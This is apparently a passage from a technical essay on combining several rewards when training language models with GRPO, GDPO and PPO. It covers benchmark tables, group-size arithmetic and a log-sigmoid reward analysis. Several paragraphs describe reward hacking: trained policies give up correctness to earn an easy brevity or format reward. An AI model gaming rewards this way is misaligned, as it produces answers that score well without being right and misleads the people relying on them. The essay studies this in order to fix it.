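The most informative comparison for this dispute is a side experiment in which Yuan and colleagues kept the fixed, equally weighted rewards and changed the algorithm. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, which is fairly easy for this model, on AIME, which is much harder, and averaged over three benchmarks.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | Average accuracy | Average format |
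|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 26.0 | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| GRPO | 72.0 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 94.4 |
| GDPO | 84.6 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 86.2 |
| PPO | 86.4 | 20.0 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

GRPO lost 18.4 points of average accuracy. GDPO avoided 15.0 points of that loss and PPO avoided 16.8. GDPO changes the effective weights, so its result does not fully rule out the addition as a cause. PPO is a better test because it uses the summed reward without standardising it within a group, but its policy learned the format much less well. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from optimising the easy rewards less, rather than from balancing the rewards better.

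The two benchmarks suggest different causes. On MATH-500, the untrained model was usually both correct and brief, so it can often produce a response that earns all three rewards, and the sum ranks such a response first. The fall from 86.4 to 72.0 is therefore mainly a failure of training, which both other algorithms largely avoided.

On AIME, correct answers often need more tokens than the length reward allows. The policy must therefore choose between a certain point for brevity and an uncertain one for correctness, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* describes. With equal weights, the short answer earns the higher expected sum under any algorithm. Neither GDPO nor PPO matched the untrained model's score of 26.0. AMRP with GRPO reached 32.0 by changing the weights, although its length score on AIME was only 41.8.

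Both explanations are therefore partly right, and the remedies can work together. AMRP added 4.7 points of accuracy to GDPO and 3.5 to PPO, much less than the 23.2 it added to GRPO. When Liu and colleagues counted a length reward only for correct answers, average accuracy improved with GDPO but not with GRPO. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept GRPO fixed and recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness just by grouping the criteria, which is hard to explain if the algorithm alone was at fault.

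### When almost no response passes every test

A pass-or-fail reward that requires every property to hold has the same problem as a gate, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. If 5% of a policy's responses to a prompt pass every test, the chance that all eight responses in a group fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

A group also gives no training signal if every response passes, so Zheng and colleagues put the chance that a group of G responses is informative at 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. If responses pass each of five independent tests 55% of the time, they pass all five about 5% of the time. In groups of eight, each test on its own gives a signal 99% of the time, compared with 34% when a response must pass all five. A sum can therefore guide the policy on nearly every prompt, even if it sometimes pushes the policy towards passing the easiest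 test.

Larger groups help, since the chance of no success falls to 19% with 32 responses. If the developer can generate only 2,048 responses per step, groups of 32 reduce the number of prompts from 256 to 64 but raise the share of responses in informative groups from 34% to 81%. Zheng and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on tool calls, also with 2,048 responses per step. As groups grew, the format reward varied within more of them, and the policy learned the format sooner.

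A developer can also combine a conjunction with partial credit. In Hu and colleagues' programming experiment, the main reward required a program to pass every test case, while smaller rewards covered valid syntax, successful compilation and running without errors. The untrained 0.5B model passed every test on only 1.75% of problems. If every problem had that pass rate, 87% of groups of eight programs would contain none that passed. GRPO with partial credit mostly improved what the smaller rewards covered. The share of programs that ran rose from 61.4% to 87.7%, but the pass rate rose only to 3.1%.

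### Does the log-sigmoid transformation survive?

Wang and colleagues tested their log-sigmoid sum with PPO and best-of-k sampling, neither of which standardises rewards within a group. The following analysis, which is not an experimental result, applies GRPO and GDPO to the four replies to the request for a private email address, using the same invented scores as before.

| Reply | Raw sum, GRPO | Log-sigmoid sum, GRPO | Log-sigmoid scores, GDPO |
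|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the private address | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.48 |
| Declines, and suggests writing to the person's public office | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Refuses flatly | 0.00 | −0.64 | −0.06 |
| Changes the subject | −1.41 | −0.96 | −0.53 |

If the developer transforms the scores and adds them before GRPO computes advantages, GRPO preserves the preference for replies that pass on both properties. It only shifts and rescales the totals, so the order of the replies and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. The public-office reply scores highest, whereas under the raw sum it ties with the reply that gives away the address.

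The transformation loses its other benefit, the smaller reward for improving a response that is already good. The two responses in the earlier example have pass probabilities of 99% and 99.9% on one property, so their log-probabilities differ by only 0.009. If they make up a whole group, GRPO divides by a similarly small standard deviation and gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as it would with the raw rewards. When every response in a group is already good, GRPO can restore the pressure to chase small and possibly meaningless differences.

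At the other extreme, standardisation sets a lower limit, which the log-sigmoid lacks. However bad one response is, its advantage in a group of eight cannot fall below −2.47. But a very bad response shrinks the differences between the others' advantages. If four responses have a utility of −0.1 and three have −0.5, the two sets' advantages differ by 1.87. Adding an eighth response at −20 reduces the difference to 0.06.

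GDPO alters the sum more, because it divides each property's log-probabilities by their own standard deviation before adding them. The total is then no longer the logarithm of the chance of passing on both properties, even if the judgements are independent. In the example, harmlessness varies less than helpfulness, so GDPO roughly doubles the relative weight of harmlessness. The flat refusal then ranks above the reply that supplies the address, although the refusal has an 11% chance of passing on both properties and the other reply has a 26% chance. Many developers would welcome this change, but it results from the spread of scores in the group, and a different set of replies could reverse it.
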